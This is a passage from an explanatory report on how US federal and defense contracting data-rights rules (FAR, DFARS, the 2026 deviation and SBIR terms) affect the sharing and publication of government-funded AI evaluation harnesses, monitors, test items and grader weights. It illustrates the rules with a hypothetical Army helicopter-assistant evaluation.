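# Do US government contracting rules on intellectual property help or hinder the sharing of AI safety tools?

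## Who may use and publish software that the US government pays for

US government contracting rules on intellectual property determine who may copy, change, pass on and publish software that federal agencies pay for. Most agencies use terms from the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the common rulebook for federal purchasing. The Defense Department, now also called the Department of War, follows its own supplement to the FAR, the DFARS, for software contracts. The contractor usually keeps ownership of the software and technical data it delivers, and the government's licence to use and disclose them is called "data rights".

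The basic DFARS terms for software date from 1995 and apply to AI safety tools just as they do to radar code. AI safety tools are software, test material or procedures for evaluating an AI system or monitoring it in use. An evaluation harness runs a model through a set of tests and records the scores. It might show an image classifier 10,000 photographs of vehicles, some with a printed sticker on the door, and count how often the sticker makes it mislabel the vehicle. A monitoring tool runs after deployment. It might read every command that an AI agent issues on an agency's network and hold any command that would delete records until a person has reviewed it.

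If an agency pays a firm to build a classifier and a harness to test it, several parties may want to use them. The agency may want to run the harness on more machines. Another agency may have bought the same classifier and want the same test. A second contractor may need the code to repair it or to compete for the next version. An allied government may want to check a system that it operates jointly with the United States. The public, including university researchers and the makers of rival models, may want to rerun the test to check the reported score. Contract terms often allow some of these uses and forbid others, so whether the rules help or hinder sharing depends on who the recipient is.

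People who work with the rules disagree about their effect. Some say the rules block sharing, or at least let contractors block it. The Department of Defense's *Open Technology Development (OTD)* (2011), a handbook for military software projects, compares the situation to a rifle that only its manufacturer may clean or repair. Others say that without protection the tools would not exist, or the best firms would not offer them. George Mason University's *Acquisition Next Playbook 6. Intellectual Property* argues along these lines that the department must respect commercial firms' intellectual property, their main asset, if it wants them to work on military problems. The Department of Defense handbook also says that the rights the government receives by default typically do allow joint development, but that the opportunity is "often squandered". If so, sharing depends on what the agency ordered,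 whether it kept the code and whether anyone published it, rather than on the rules.

### The source of the money sets the licence

According to the Defense Information Systems Agency's (DISA) guidance to its own suppliers, a firm that writes code under a defense contract generally keeps the copyright unless the parties agree to assign it to the government. Under the standard clause, *Rights in Other Than Commercial Computer Software* (2025), numbered 252.227-7014, the government gets a royalty-free, worldwide, nonexclusive and irrevocable licence, and the contractor keeps all other rights. Since 1 February 2026 contracting officers have used a replacement text, the Department of War's *Class Deviation—Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 27*. It keeps the same licence categories and funding test, so what follows applies to both texts except where noted.

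How wide the licence is depends on who paid for development. If the government paid for all of it, the government has unlimited rights. Mixed funding yields government purpose rights, and development entirely at private expense yields restricted rights. (Commercial software, which an agency normally takes on the seller's own licence, falls outside this scheme, and so does work under the SBIR program for small firms, which has special protection.)

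Under this test, private expense means costs that the firm did not allocate to a government contract, plus costs that it charged to "indirect cost pools", the overhead accounts whose costs a company spreads across all its work. A firm's own research budget therefore counts as private money even when overhead charges on government contracts help fund it. Funding is mixed when a firm charged part of the development directly to a government contract and paid for the rest at private expense.

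If a firm spends more than the fixed price of its contract, the overrun does not count as private funding. For example, if a firm agrees to build the sticker harness for $1 million and spends $1.3 million, the extra $300,000 does not turn a government-funded project into one with mixed funding.

A program counts as "developed" only once someone has run it successfully and tested it enough to show reasonable experts that it can be expected to do its job. If a firm starts a government contract with a half-working monitor and finishes it under that contract, the monitor probably has mixed funding, even if the firm thought it was already developed.

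The parties apply the test to the smallest separable piece of the software that is practicable, such as a single subroutine. Suppose the firm wrote an evaluation harness's scoring routine years ago at its own expense, and the agency paid for the rest. The agency then holds unlimited rights in the code that loads the photographs and queries the classifier, but restricted rights in the code that turns answers into a score. It could publish the loading and querying code, but outsiders could not reproduce the scores with that code alone. David Wheeler (2016) warns in *Publicly Releasing Open Source Software Developed for the U.S. Government*, a guide for non-lawyers, that some contractors deliberately embed a component they control and design everything else to depend on it.

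### What each licence allows

Under unlimited rights, the government may run, change, copy and share all or any part of the software "for any purpose whatsoever", and it may let anyone else do the same. That includes putting it on a public website. Wheeler cites guidance from a university association that such a licence gives the government essentially the same rights as the copyright owner. There are small differences; for example, the government cannot assign the copyright or sue for infringement of it.

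Government purpose rights let the US government use the software internally in any way. The government may also release the software to outsiders and authorize them to use, change and pass it on, but only for US government purposes. A government purpose is any activity in which the US government is a party, including competitive procurement, cooperative agreements with international defense organizations, and sales or transfers to foreign governments. Government purposes do not include commercial use.

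Government purpose rights last five years unless the parties negotiate a different period, after which the government has unlimited rights. The period starts when the parties sign the contract, modification or option that required the development, not when the software is delivered. If a contract for a harness is signed in March 2026 and the harness is delivered in March 2029, the restriction would end in March 2031, two years after delivery. Five years is a longer wait for a test of AI models than for a logistics program, because the models that the harness was built around will probably be out of service before anyone outside can check the results.

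Restricted rights are much narrower, and their definition seems to have been written for much older computers. The government may use the program on only one computer at a time, and no more than one terminal or processor may access it unless the contract permits that. The government may make a reasonable number of copies for backup, archiving and modification. It may also modify the program, but the modified version stays under the same limits. An agency may transfer the program to another agency without the licensor's permission, provided that it destroys all its own copies and notifies the licensor. Other contractors may use the program only for listed jobs: diagnosing and correcting faults, combining it with other software, responding to urgent tactical situations, making emergency repairs, and supporting program management and oversight. They may not reverse engineer it for any other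 purpose. Read literally, this licence would not cover an evaluation that runs on dozens of processors at once, so an agency that buys a privately developed evaluation harness needs to negotiate wider terms before it can use the harness properly.

Set against the five kinds of recipient, the categories come out as follows.

| Recipient | Unlimited rights | Government purpose rights | Restricted rights |
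|---|---|---|---|
| Buying agency | Any use | Any use | One computer at a time, plus backups and modification |
| Other agencies | Yes | Yes | By transfer only; the first agency must destroy its copies |
| Other contractors | Yes, for any purpose | For government work, under nondisclosure terms | For listed repair, integration and oversight jobs |
| Allied governments | Yes, if export and security law permit | For government purposes, under nondisclosure terms and the same laws | Not without the contractor's agreement |
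| The public | Yes | Not until the period ends | No |

The nondisclosure terms in the middle column determine what a second laboratory could do with the harness. A recipient either works under a contract with a standard protective clause or signs a prescribed agreement. Under the agreement, the recipient may use the code only for government purposes and may share it only with subcontractors and suppliers who need it for their bids or contracts. The recipient must destroy its copies within 30 days of an agreed date, and the original contractor can sue it directly for a breach. So under government purpose rights, a university group could rerun the sticker test on the government's behalf, but it could not give the code to a journal reviewer who doubted the result or release it for open replication.

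The parties can also negotiate a special licence in place of a standard category. The government may not accept less than restricted rights in software, but the parties can agree to nearly anything above that minimum, including a shorter government purpose period or immediate publication. However, the contractor has no duty to sell more than the standard grant, and the Department of War tells its contracting officers to seek additional rights generally only when they need to disclose the software outside the government, or when the savings from competition will likely exceed the price of those rights. An agency that wanted to publish a harness could argue that it meets the first condition.

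### A right to code that nobody delivered

A software licence is of little use to the government without a copy of the software. The DFARS clauses do not themselves require a contractor to deliver software, as the Defense Department's Data Rights Team pointed out in a brochure, *Better Buying Power* (2014), so the government has to write specific delivery requirements into each contract. The brochure adds that access alone may not protect the government's interests.

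Wheeler found it "all too common" for the government to hold a right to source code and yet not have the source code. This can easily happen with AI testing, where an agency often wants the test results more than the software that produced them. Suppose a contract asks for an evaluation of a classifier. The contractor builds the test harness at government expense, runs it on its own servers and sends the agency a report. By Wheeler's reading of the clause, the government has rights in the harness because it paid for the development, whether or not the contract listed the software as a deliverable. But it has no copy of the code.

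Ordering "software" should avoid this problem, because the DFARS definition of computer software includes source code and related material needed to recreate or recompile the program. Wheeler still advises agencies to test what they receive. He says they should accept code only in the form a programmer would choose for making changes, never as a printout, and should be able to rebuild the program with one simple command. He also recommends asking for build instructions and the full history of changes. If a harness fails these tests, the agency that paid for it would have trouble rerunning it, and outsiders would have even more.

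An agency that forgot to order software may still be able to get it if the contract contains a deferred ordering clause. The clause lets the government order any software generated under the contract until three years after it accepted the last of the other deliverables or three years after termination, whichever is later. The 2026 text directs contracting officers to specify the software they want, set a delivery schedule and, where practicable, have bidders price each item separately. But it also makes it policy to acquire only the software and rights "necessary to satisfy agency needs". A program office that needs a working monitor may well conclude that it does not need the monitor's source code, and outsiders' interest in checking the monitor is not obviously an agency need.

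### Assertions and markings

A contractor that wants to limit the government's rights to software must claim the limit in writing before the contract is awarded and again on the software itself.

A written claim that software will be delivered with restrictions is called an assertion. Each bidder attaches a list of its assertions to its offer, identifying the software, the basis for the restrictions (generally private funding), the rights category claimed, and the person or company making the claim. A bidder that omits the list gets a chance to supply it and becomes ineligible if it does not. After the award, the contractor may add entries based on new information or inadvertent omissions, unless the omission would have materially affected the choice of winner.

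The agency also has the most bargaining power at this point. It is not allowed to make bidders give up more than the standard rights in privately developed software as a condition of winning. But it can weigh the effect of the restrictions when it compares offers, and Wheeler urges agencies to give higher ratings to bidders who offer more than the minimum. Two firms offering equally good monitors would then compete partly on openness.

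A contractor claims restrictions on software by marking it with a prescribed legend that gives the contract number and the contractor's name and address. A government purpose legend also gives an expiration date. Anyone who copies the marked code must copy the legend too. If the contractor delivers software without a legend, the government is presumed to have unlimited rights. The contractor then has six months to ask for permission to add one. It must show that the omission was inadvertent and accept that the government is not liable for any release in the meantime.

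Removing an unjustified legend takes more effort than exploiting a missing one. If a contractor puts a restricted rights legend on a harness that the government wholly funded, the contracting officer needs reasonable grounds to challenge it, and wanting wider rights does not count. The contractor has 60 days to respond, or longer if it asks for an extension. If the contracting officer then rules against the legend and the contractor appeals, the government must respect the legend until the appeal ends, except in urgent or compelling circumstances. Some of these disputes end up in court. Meanwhile, Wheeler notes that wrong markings spread as people copy marked material into other work. An unchallenged error therefore has the same practical effect as a valid restriction, and the official responsible for challenging it may have no particular reason to care whether outsiders can run the test.

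### How the civilian clause differs

Outside the Defense Department, the usual clause is FAR 52.227-14, which treats copyright quite differently. Wheeler's account is based on the December 2007 version. The government receives unlimited rights in software that the contractor first produces under the contract, and may publish it. Unless the contractor gets permission, it may not assert copyright in that software and cannot release the code as open source.

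Permission can come from a letter or from Alternate IV, a variant of the clause. Once the contractor has permission, it may publish the software, and the government permanently loses the power to distribute copies to the public.

A well-meaning official might give away the government's power to publish software it paid for. Suppose a university team builds a harness for a civilian agency and asks for permission to assert copyright, explaining that it wants to release the code under an open-source licence. If the contracting officer agrees, but the team then starts a company and keeps the code private, the agency cannot publish the code even though it paid for all of it. Under FAR guidance, contracting officers should grant such requests only when doing so will enhance appropriate dissemination or use, but Wheeler observes that they would have to foresee all the future uses of the software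 to judge that well. He proposes making the permission conditional on immediate public release under a named open-source licence.

The defense clause avoids the dilemma, at least for software that the government fully funded. The contractor has the copyright, the government has unlimited rights, and either can publish the software without asking the other. On this point, the military rules make sharing easier than the civilian ones do.

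### The 2026 rewrite of the defense text

The department replaced the DFARS text as part of a wider effort under two executive orders to shorten federal purchasing rules. It used a class deviation, an instruction that changes the rules for a whole class of contracts ahead of formal rulemaking. The deviation, number 2026-O0036, was issued on 21 January 2026 and took effect on 1 February.

Older guides use different clause numbers. A combined clause for software and technical data, 252.227-7989, now covers what 252.227-7014 covered. Bidders' assertions now fall under 252.227-7992, the protective clause for contractors who receive marked software is 252.227-7994, deferred ordering is 252.227-7995, and challenges to markings fall under 252.227-7997.

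*DFARS Overhaul Class Deviations*, a commentary by the law firm Wiley, describes some deeper changes. The government now has six years, up from three, to challenge a restriction, counted from final payment or delivery, whichever is later. There is no time limit if the restriction is fraudulent. Contracting officers must now resolve questions about asserted restrictions before the award; under earlier guidance, they were supposed to avoid such challenges in most competitions. The rule on separable pieces now also states that "agencies" should determine the source of funds, and Wiley wonders whether this moves control over that decision from the contractor to the government. If it does, a contractor would find it harder to restrict the scoring routine in the earlier example. All of these changes favor the government and could make sharing more likely, but they help only if officials use them.

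The deviation also deletes the "special works" clause, which gave the government the copyright itself. Wheeler had recommended that clause for agencies that wanted to publish code and enforce its open-source licence in court. Such agencies must now negotiate for the same result.

The software terms are in use but still open to revision. The deviation stays in force until the department rescinds it or incorporates it into the regulations. The Department of War's official list, *DFARS Revolutionary FAR Overhaul Class Deviations*, shows no revision of the Part 227 text in its entries up to March 2026. Wiley's commentary flags later revisions to the parts on negotiated contracts and foreign purchases, the latest in an update of 7 August 2026, but none to Part 227. Formal rulemaking has started on the FAR side. Wiley's *FAR and DFARS Overhaul* reports that the government published proposed rules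 for 20 parts on 23 June 2026 and planned more during the year. For the defense supplement, *DoD Seeks Contractors' Input on Major Defense FAR Supplement Overhaul*, from the law firm Jackson Lewis, reports a letter of 13 February 2026 in which the department asked contractors to suggest changes. The software terms may also be easier to revise than the terms for technical data. Wheeler noted in 2016 that the statute against forcing contractors to give up their rights covered only technical data, and that the department had extended it to software by regulation.

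### Who may publish

Wheeler's guide is best known for a table of who may release government-funded software as open source. The full version appears in an appendix to the Department of Defense's 2011 handbook, and most of it still matches the current rules. The row on federal employees rests on copyright law, which the rewrite of the purchasing rules does not change. The rows on ordinary defense contracts match both the 2025 clause and the 2026 policy text. The rows on SBIR contracts are out of date, because a 20-year protection period has replaced the five years Wheeler describes. The defense special works rows now matter only for older contracts. The civilian rows need checking, because the FAR overhaul has also produced a revised Part 27. Wheeler rightly recommends starting by finding the contract and reading the version of the clause it contains.

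| Who wrote the code, and with whose money | May the government publish it? | May the contractor publish it? |
|---|---|---|
| Federal employee, as part of official duties | Yes; it has no copyright protection in the US | No contractor involved |
| Defense contractor, government money only | Yes | Yes |
| Defense contractor, mixed funding, first five years | No | Yes |
| Defense contractor, mixed funding, after five years | Yes | Yes |
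| Defense contractor, private money only | No, unless it negotiates the right | Yes |
| Civilian contractor under FAR 52.227-14 (2007), no permission to assert copyright | Yes | No |
| Civilian contractor under FAR 52.227-14 (2007), with permission | No | Yes |

These are defaults, and a contract can change any of them. Every row has at least one "yes", so under the standard clauses somebody always has the intellectual property rights to publish software written for the government. Where only the contractor has those rights, publication depends on the contractor's business interests, and a firm that sells access to its harness has an obvious reason to refuse. The complaint about blocked sharing is strongest in that case and weakest for a tool that the Defense Department funded completely, which either of two parties could publish as far as data rights are concerned.

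Alternate I, a variant of the defense clause meant for research contracts, tries to use the contractor's commercial motive to get software distributed. The government does not publish the software if the contractor puts it on sale within 24 months of the delivery date and keeps it reasonably available. Wheeler (2008), in *Questions and Answers for 2008 "Open Source Software and DoD" Webinar*, said the variant was rarely used and thought the concession unlikely to be necessary now that open-source release is an option. Outsiders could buy and run an AI safety tool sold under this arrangement, but they would have no guarantee that they would be allowed to inspect the code, modify it or publish an improved version.

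Publishing software can require more than data rights, because patents, classification, a distribution statement in the contract, or export controls may also restrict it. According to Wheeler, once the responsible department approves software for public release, the main export regulations treat it as public and no longer restrict it. A contractor cannot rely on a defense official's informal permission instead, because in most cases the department has no authority to grant export licences.

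Someone must also decide to release the software. A 2009 Defense Department memorandum, which Wheeler quotes, states that software developed for the government should be released to the public if a program manager or comparable official finds that release is in the government's interest, if the government has the necessary rights, and if no other law prevents it. Wheeler adds that it is not always obvious who has the authority to decide. He advises settling the matter before the work begins, for instance by naming open source in the contract as the planned way of maintaining the software.

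## How the defense rules classify the parts of an AI evaluation

The DFARS licence categories apply separately to each item a contractor supplies, so the government can receive the parts of a single AI evaluation under several licences. A hypothetical contract shows how this works.

Suppose an Army office signs a contract with a testing firm on 1 March 2026 to measure how often an AI assistant for helicopter mechanics gives dangerous advice. The firm has already built a harness core, the program that sends questions to a model and computes the scores. It spent $1 million of its own money on the core and has never offered it to the public. The Army pays $1.5 million for adapters, which connect the core to assistants from different vendors, and for a monitoring module, which flags suspect answers once mechanics start using the assistant.

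The Army also pays, on separately priced contract lines, for 2,000 test items (questions with reference answers), a grading model that marks each answer safe or unsafe, a manual, and a report on the results. The firm writes 1,600 of the items for the contract and takes the other 400 from a collection it wrote earlier at its own expense. To make the grading model, the firm starts with a small language model that it trained with its own money, then fine-tunes it (trains it further) at the Army's expense on 10,000 answers that mechanics have marked.

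The firm, the contract and all the figures are made up. The rules are those of the February 2026 text.

| Part | Probable class | Who paid | Government's licence | Could the Army publish it now? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harness core | Software | Firm | Restricted rights | No |
| Adapters and monitoring module | Software | Army | Unlimited rights | Yes |
| 1,600 new test items | Technical data, if technical in nature | Army | Unlimited rights | Yes |
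| 400 older test items | Technical data, if technical in nature | Firm | Limited rights | No |
| Grading model | Disputed | Both | Disputed; perhaps government purpose rights | Probably not before March 2031 |
| Manual | Software documentation | Makes no difference | Unlimited rights | Yes |
| Results report and test logs | Studies and test data | Makes no difference | Unlimited rights | Yes, minus any restricted items they quote |

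### The code

The firm developed the core software entirely at private expense, so the Army gets restricted rights in it, provided that the firm listed the core in its assertions and marked it. The Army fully funded the adapters and the monitoring module, so it has unlimited rights in both. Officials trace the funding of each portion separately, so the firm has to keep the pieces apart. In *How Gov't AI Protections May Affect Contractors' Data Rights*, Evans and Conroy (2024) expect the government to get government purpose rights in the core's scoring routine if the firm rewrites it with Army money.

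If nobody could separate the pieces, the whole $2.5 million program would have mixed funding. The size of the firm's 40% share would not matter, because the rule depends only on whether both sides paid. The Army would then hold government purpose rights in everything until March 2031 and unlimited rights after that. An outside researcher might prefer this, because they could get the complete harness after five years, though they would get nothing before then. If the code is separable, the researcher can have the adapters today but may never get the core, because restricted rights have no standard expiry date.

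The Department of Defense's *Intellectual Property Guidebook for DoD Acquisition* (2025) calls the patchwork of rights that results from separable portions "Swiss cheese" data rights. It recommends treating each restricted component as a black box and describing its functions and connections well enough for another supplier to build a substitute. The government has unlimited rights in such descriptions, known as form, fit and function data, regardless of who paid for the component.

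Describing a part so that others can build a substitute works better for a fuel pump than for a scoring routine. A substitute pump has to fit and deliver enough fuel, while a substitute scoring routine has to give every answer the same score as the original. A description exact enough for that would probably contain the scoring formula. Because the definition of computer software includes algorithms and formulae, the firm could argue that the description is itself restricted software. The Army can reduce the problem by requiring the results report to set out the scoring method in full, since the government gets unlimited rights in reports that the contract calls for.

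The guidebook also warns that the DFARS test does not count money as government funding if it was paid through an other transaction agreement, a type of contract that falls outside the standard acquisition rules and lets the parties negotiate intellectual property terms freely. Suppose the Army had itself paid the $1 million for the core through such an agreement two years earlier. Unless that agreement spelled out the government's rights, the firm could bring the core to the new contract as privately funded software, although taxpayers had paid for all of it.

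### The manual, the results and the test items

The manual is easy to classify because the government has unlimited rights in any software documentation that the contract requires the firm to deliver, even documentation for a privately funded program. Documentation here means user manuals, installation instructions and similar material, but not design details, which count as software. The Army can therefore publish instructions for running the core, but not an explanation of how it works.

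The report is nearly as easy to classify. The government gets unlimited rights in studies, analyses, test data and similar data produced for the contract if the contract specified that work, regardless of who funded it. *Rights in Technical Data* (2025), the codified clause that the 2026 text replaced, has the same rule in almost the same words, so older contracts should give the same result. If the firm runs an extra analysis on its own initiative and mentions it in a meeting, the Army cannot use this rule to claim unlimited rights in it, because the contract did not specify that analysis.

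Test logs, which record every question, answer and score, are test data in the ordinary sense. The Army still has to order them. Because the logs quote the firm's 400 older items, the Army would have to remove those items before publishing the logs.

The test items are harder to classify. The definition of computer software excludes databases, and a database is any collection of data in a form that a computer can process. A file of 2,000 questions and answers fits that description, so it probably counts as technical data. Technical data means recorded information "of a scientific or technical nature", which surely includes questions about rotor bolts.

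The items may also count as "test data", which would give the Army unlimited rights no matter who paid for them. The 2026 clause does not define the term. Engineers who test aircraft normally use it for the measurements a test produces, while AI developers use it for the examples fed into a test. The answer hardly matters for the 1,600 new items, because the Army paid for them and has a good claim to unlimited rights either way. The firm has the better argument on the 400 older items, because it did not produce them for this contract. It would expect limited rights, under which the Army may use those items internally but may not publish them.

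Limited rights are somewhat looser than the restricted rights that apply to the core. They don't confine use to one computer, and the Army may show most limited-rights data to a foreign government for evaluation or information if that serves US interests. An allied army considering the same assistant could therefore see the 400 items without the firm's consent, but it could not receive the core.

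Some safety tests contain nothing technical. If the Army added 200 conversations in which an exhausted mechanic insults the assistant or hints at suicide, the firm could argue that they are neither software nor technical data. Evans and Conroy point out that a database can fall outside both categories under the defense rules, and give the example of a file of benefit claims and their resolutions. The Department of Defense's *Acquisition and Management of Contractor-Prepared Data* (2025), the manual for defense offices on ordering data, confirms that no standard licence covers such material. The government must negotiate one even to use it. The Army could answer that the conversations are technical because the firm wrote them to measure how a machine performs. It would be safer to settle the licence before signing the contract, or to have Army employees write the conversations.

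### Weights, training data and prompts

The definitions do not mention model weights, the millions or billions of numbers, set during training, that determine how a model behaves. Lawyers could put the grading model's weights in either category.

The grader's weights could be classified as software or as a database. One can argue that they are software because the grader does nothing useful without them, and the definition of software includes formulae and "related material" that would enable someone to recreate the program. On this view, training is an unusual way of writing code. One can also argue that they are a database, because a weights file holds numbers rather than instructions, and a separate program reads those numbers and does the arithmetic. The definitions don't settle the question, since each category excludes the other.

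If the weights are software, the dispute is over who funded them. The firm paid for the original model and the Army paid for the fine-tuning. The firm will say the Army bought a small adjustment to a private product, and the Army will say the model it received did not exist before the contract. National Law Review's *Artificial Intelligence in Defense Contracting* (2026), an article by lawyers at Bradley, warns contractors that the government may claim that fine-tuned weights were developed under the contract even if the underlying model was entirely commercial.

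Evans and Conroy also point out that retraining may alter only a few parts of a neural network, and a contractor may have no records showing which ones. The contractor generally has to prove private funding. If nobody can separate the old parts from the new, the likely classification is mixed funding, and the Army would hold government purpose rights until March 2031.

The firm's choice of training method could change that result. Some methods leave the original weights unchanged and save the changes in a small separate file. The Army would then have a strong claim to unlimited rights in the small file but only restricted rights in the original model. It could publish the file, but nobody could use it without the model. The firm could justify such a method on engineering grounds, but it would create the kind of dependence that Wheeler warns about.

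If the weights are technical data, the Army could also argue that it has unlimited rights in them because the grader cannot operate without them. The Army has unlimited rights in technical data necessary for installation, operation, maintenance or training, whoever paid, except for detailed manufacturing or process data. Evans and Conroy say that the Department of Defense has historically read a similar provision for commercial products very broadly and could try to extend it to datasets. But the typical items listed in the department's manual are installation drawings, technical manuals and training materials. Those are documents for people to read, so it would be a stretch to include a weights file.

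It seems better to classify weights as software, though a judge could reasonably disagree. Doing so treats a trained grader like the hand-written grader it replaces, and it does not give the government a privately funded model merely because the model needs its weights to run.

The 10,000 marked answers used for fine-tuning look like a database of technical data. The Army paid for them, so it should have unlimited rights, but it did not list them as a deliverable. If the contract has a deferred ordering clause, the Army can still ask for them, and according to the department's manual it would pay only for converting, copying and delivering them. An agency can learn that such files exist by requiring a data accession list, an index of the internal data the contractor generated during the work.

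Prompts are hard to classify because they could fit three categories. The firm gives its grader a page of instructions on what counts as dangerous advice. The page causes a computer to perform a specific operation, which is close to the definition of a computer program. It also resembles operating instructions, which would make it documentation, which carries unlimited rights. Or it could count as recorded technical information. If the firm wrote the page under the contract, the Army has a good claim to unlimited rights under any of these classifications. If the firm wrote it earlier and built it into the core, the firm will claim that it is restricted software.

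No regulation, ruling or official guidance from 2025 or 2026 appears to settle these questions. The February 2026 rewrite left the definition of software essentially unchanged. The 2025 guidebook refers readers to the DFARS for test data, analyses and studies. SOF AT&L's *Intellectual Property from the Government Perspective* (2026), a February slide deck by special operations acquisition lawyers, lists AI among several technologies and includes the question of what the nature of the intellectual property is.

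Section 1513 of the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2026 lists model weights separately from source code and software, according to LexBlog's summary. That could help someone arguing that weights are not software, but the section deals with cybersecurity and assigns no data rights. Subject to Inquiry's *GSA AI Procurement Rules Would Introduce New Disclosure and Use Rights Requirements* (2026) describes a draft civilian AI clause that leaves base models with the contractor, but the clause does not settle how defense rules classify weights. In May 2026 the Bradley lawyers wrote that there was "no clear regulatory answer" on mixed funding or on fine-tuned weights.

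This uncertainty discourages sharing. Evans and Conroy advise contractors to consider offering only static models, updating datasets outside the contract, and changing delivery terms so that the government cannot obtain datasets even where it may have rights in them. The advice is sensible for a firm that could lose its main asset through a badly drafted contract, but it may leave the government without the parts an outsider would need to check a test. The parties can avoid much of this problem by negotiating a special licence that specifies who may have each of the weights, training data and prompts.

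### What an outsider could rerun

Suppose the Army publishes everything it clearly can: the adapters, the monitoring module, the 1,600 new items, the manual, the report and the edited logs. A university researcher could then recompute the report's averages from the logged scores and check the logged answers for bad grading. If she had access to the assistant, she could also ask it the 1,600 questions again. But she could not rerun the evaluation, because the core and the grader would be missing.

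How much this matters depends on how the failures are distributed. Suppose the report found dangerous advice in 120 of 2,000 answers, or 6%, and 80 of those failures came from the 400 older items, which the firm had refined over several years to elicit failures. The researcher, using only the published items, would find 40 failures in 1,600 answers, or 2.5%, and might conclude that the report had exaggerated the danger, even if neither side had made a mistake.

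The missing grader could cause a similar error. If the researcher builds her own and it disagrees with the original on just 3% of the 2,000 answers, that is 60 answers, half the number of reported failures. If all 60 disagreements went in the same direction, the failure rate could fall to 3% or rise to 9%. She would also have to guess at any settings hidden in the core, such as how many times it retries a failed request or how it words the question. If her result differs from the firm's, she cannot tell whether the cause is her grader, her settings, an update to the assistant or a mistake in the original test. A single restricted component is enough to create this doubt if the score depends on it.

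To reproduce the score, she would need the same assistant version, items, prompts, settings, scoring code and grader. Even then, a model that generates words partly at random may give slightly different answers each time.

The Army can get a second opinion on the core without publishing it. Restricted rights let it show the software to a "covered Government support contractor", an outside adviser that helps the government manage or oversee a program and has no affiliation with the developer or its direct competitors. The adviser could inspect the scoring routine and run it within the licence's limits, which would catch many errors. But the public would have to trust an adviser chosen by the Army and unable to release the code.

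### Why an agency might keep test items back

Unlimited rights allow the Army to publish the 1,600 items but do not oblige it to, and it has good reason to hesitate. AI developers train models on enormous amounts of internet text, so if the questions and reference answers are online, a later version of the assistant may have learned them. Its score would then partly measure memory, a problem called contamination. This is especially worrying in a safety test because a model could learn the right answer to a published question about one rotor bolt and still give dangerous advice about another.

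Hugh Zhang and colleagues (2024) looked for this effect in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*. They commissioned about 1,200 new problems to match the style and difficulty of GSM8k, a widely used public set, and compared models' scores on the two. Accuracy was up to 8% lower on the new problems. Models that were better at reproducing the public problems tended to have larger drops, which suggests memorization. But many of the strongest models showed little or no drop, so a published test can still be useful for some models.

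Coding tests provide more recent evidence. In *The SWE-Bench Illusion* (2025), Shanchao Liang, Spandan Garg and Roshanak Zilouchian Moghaddam gave models a written description of a software bug and asked which file contained the bug, without showing them the code. Models were right up to 76% of the time on SWE-bench Verified, a popular public benchmark, but at most 53% of the time on projects outside the benchmark. Some of the gap may come from general familiarity with the benchmark's well-known projects, so the result suggests, but does not prove, that the models had memorized the test itself.

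Keeping the questions secret also has drawbacks. Outsiders cannot check the reference answers for errors or judge whether the questions are fair. A vendor whose assistant failed could reasonably complain about being judged on questions it was not allowed to see.

A common compromise is to publish the method and a sample of the items and hold back the rest. Zhang and colleagues did this with their new problems and promised to release the full set by the end of 2025. The Army could publish 100 randomly chosen items with the scoring rules, keep 1,500 for testing, and release those when it replaces them. Until then, vendors could submit their models to the Army for testing. The Army could also publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the hidden file, a short code that would reveal any later change to the items. It would have to edit the hidden questions out of the logs too.

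The Army can choose this schedule itself for the 1,600 items. For the 400 older ones, it needs the firm's permission at every step, even to release retired items that are no longer useful as a secret test. The firm might still refuse, for instance because it sells the same items to other customers. An agency that plans to keep its test items secret for a while therefore still has good reason to obtain unlimited rights in them.

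## SBIR data rights and AI testing software from small firms

Under the ordinary defense rules, the government gets broad rights in software it pays for. SBIR contracts are a major exception. An agency can pay the whole cost of an evaluation harness under an SBIR contract and still receive only restricted rights in the code, the same licence it would get if the firm had built the harness with its own money.

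Congress created the Small Business Innovation Research (SBIR) program in 1982. Federal agencies that spend $100 million or more a year on outside research must set aside 3.2% of that money for it. The Congressional Research Service's *Small Business Research Programs Reauthorized After Six-Month Lapse* (2026) reports $4.4 billion in SBIR awards in fiscal year 2022. A smaller related program, Small Business Technology Transfer (STTR), funds small firms that work with universities and other research institutions, and gives the government the same data rights.

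### What the government receives

The defense terms are in DFARS clause 252.227-7018, *Rights in Other Than Commercial Technical Data and Computer Software* (2025). It defines SBIR data as all technical data and software a firm develops or generates while carrying out a Phase I, II or III contract or subcontract. For 20 years from contract award, the government has restricted rights in the software and limited rights in the technical data. After that it has government purpose rights, which never expire. The Department of Defense's *Class Deviation* of January 2026 rewrote much of the surrounding text but still defines the period as 20 years.

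The helicopter example shows how much this changes. The table covers only the parts the Army paid for and assumes the firm marked its work properly.

| Part of the evaluation | Ordinary defense contract | SBIR contract, first 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| Adapters and monitoring module | Unlimited rights | Restricted rights |
| 1,600 new test items, if technical in nature | Unlimited rights | Limited rights |
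| Results report and test logs | Unlimited rights | Limited rights |
| User manual | Unlimited rights | Unlimited rights |
| Form, fit and function data | Unlimited rights | Unlimited rights |

The row on results may matter most for AI safety. The SBIR clause has its own list of items that carry unlimited rights, and test data is not on it. If the firm reports that the assistant gives dangerous advice in 6% of its answers, the Army can share the report within the government but needs the firm's permission to publish it.

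The clause gives the government unlimited rights in software documentation; form, fit and function data; and whatever is necessary for installation, operation, maintenance or training. The government also has unlimited rights in corrections to material it supplied, in anything the firm has already released without restrictions, and in anything the government could already use freely under another contract. An agency would probably lose if it argued that the item on installation and operation gives it unlimited rights in every program. Read literally, that item covers software as well as technical data, and every program is necessary for its own operation. But this reading would eliminate the restricted rights that the same clause grants a few paragraphs later.

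During the rulemaking, one commenter objected to giving the government unlimited rights in documentation. The Department of Defense replied in the preamble to its final rule, the *Defense Federal Acquisition Regulation Supplement* (2024), that a statute already gives the government unlimited rights in data needed to operate or maintain a product, and that manuals are such data.

An agency could use the manual to make some safety information public. Documentation includes material that explains what the software can do, so the Army could require a monitoring tool's manual to state how often the tool misses a dangerous command. The firm would have a hard time arguing that this doesn't explain the tool's capabilities. This would not work for a report on someone else's model, but Army employees could run the harness themselves, within the one-computer limit of restricted rights. Those results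 should not count as SBIR data, because the firm would not have produced them under its contract.

### How protection follows the work

Phase III contracts often involve much more money than the earlier phases, and none of it comes from the SBIR budget. A contract counts as Phase III if it derives from, extends or completes earlier SBIR work, according to the statute quoted in *Small Business Innovation Research (SBIR)*, a paper by a joint panel of government and industry members. A Phase III award "must include SBIR/STTR Data Rights protection". The Small Business Technology Council (SBTC, 2023), the trade association for small technology firms, quoted this requirement from the policy directive of the Small Business Administration, which oversees the program.

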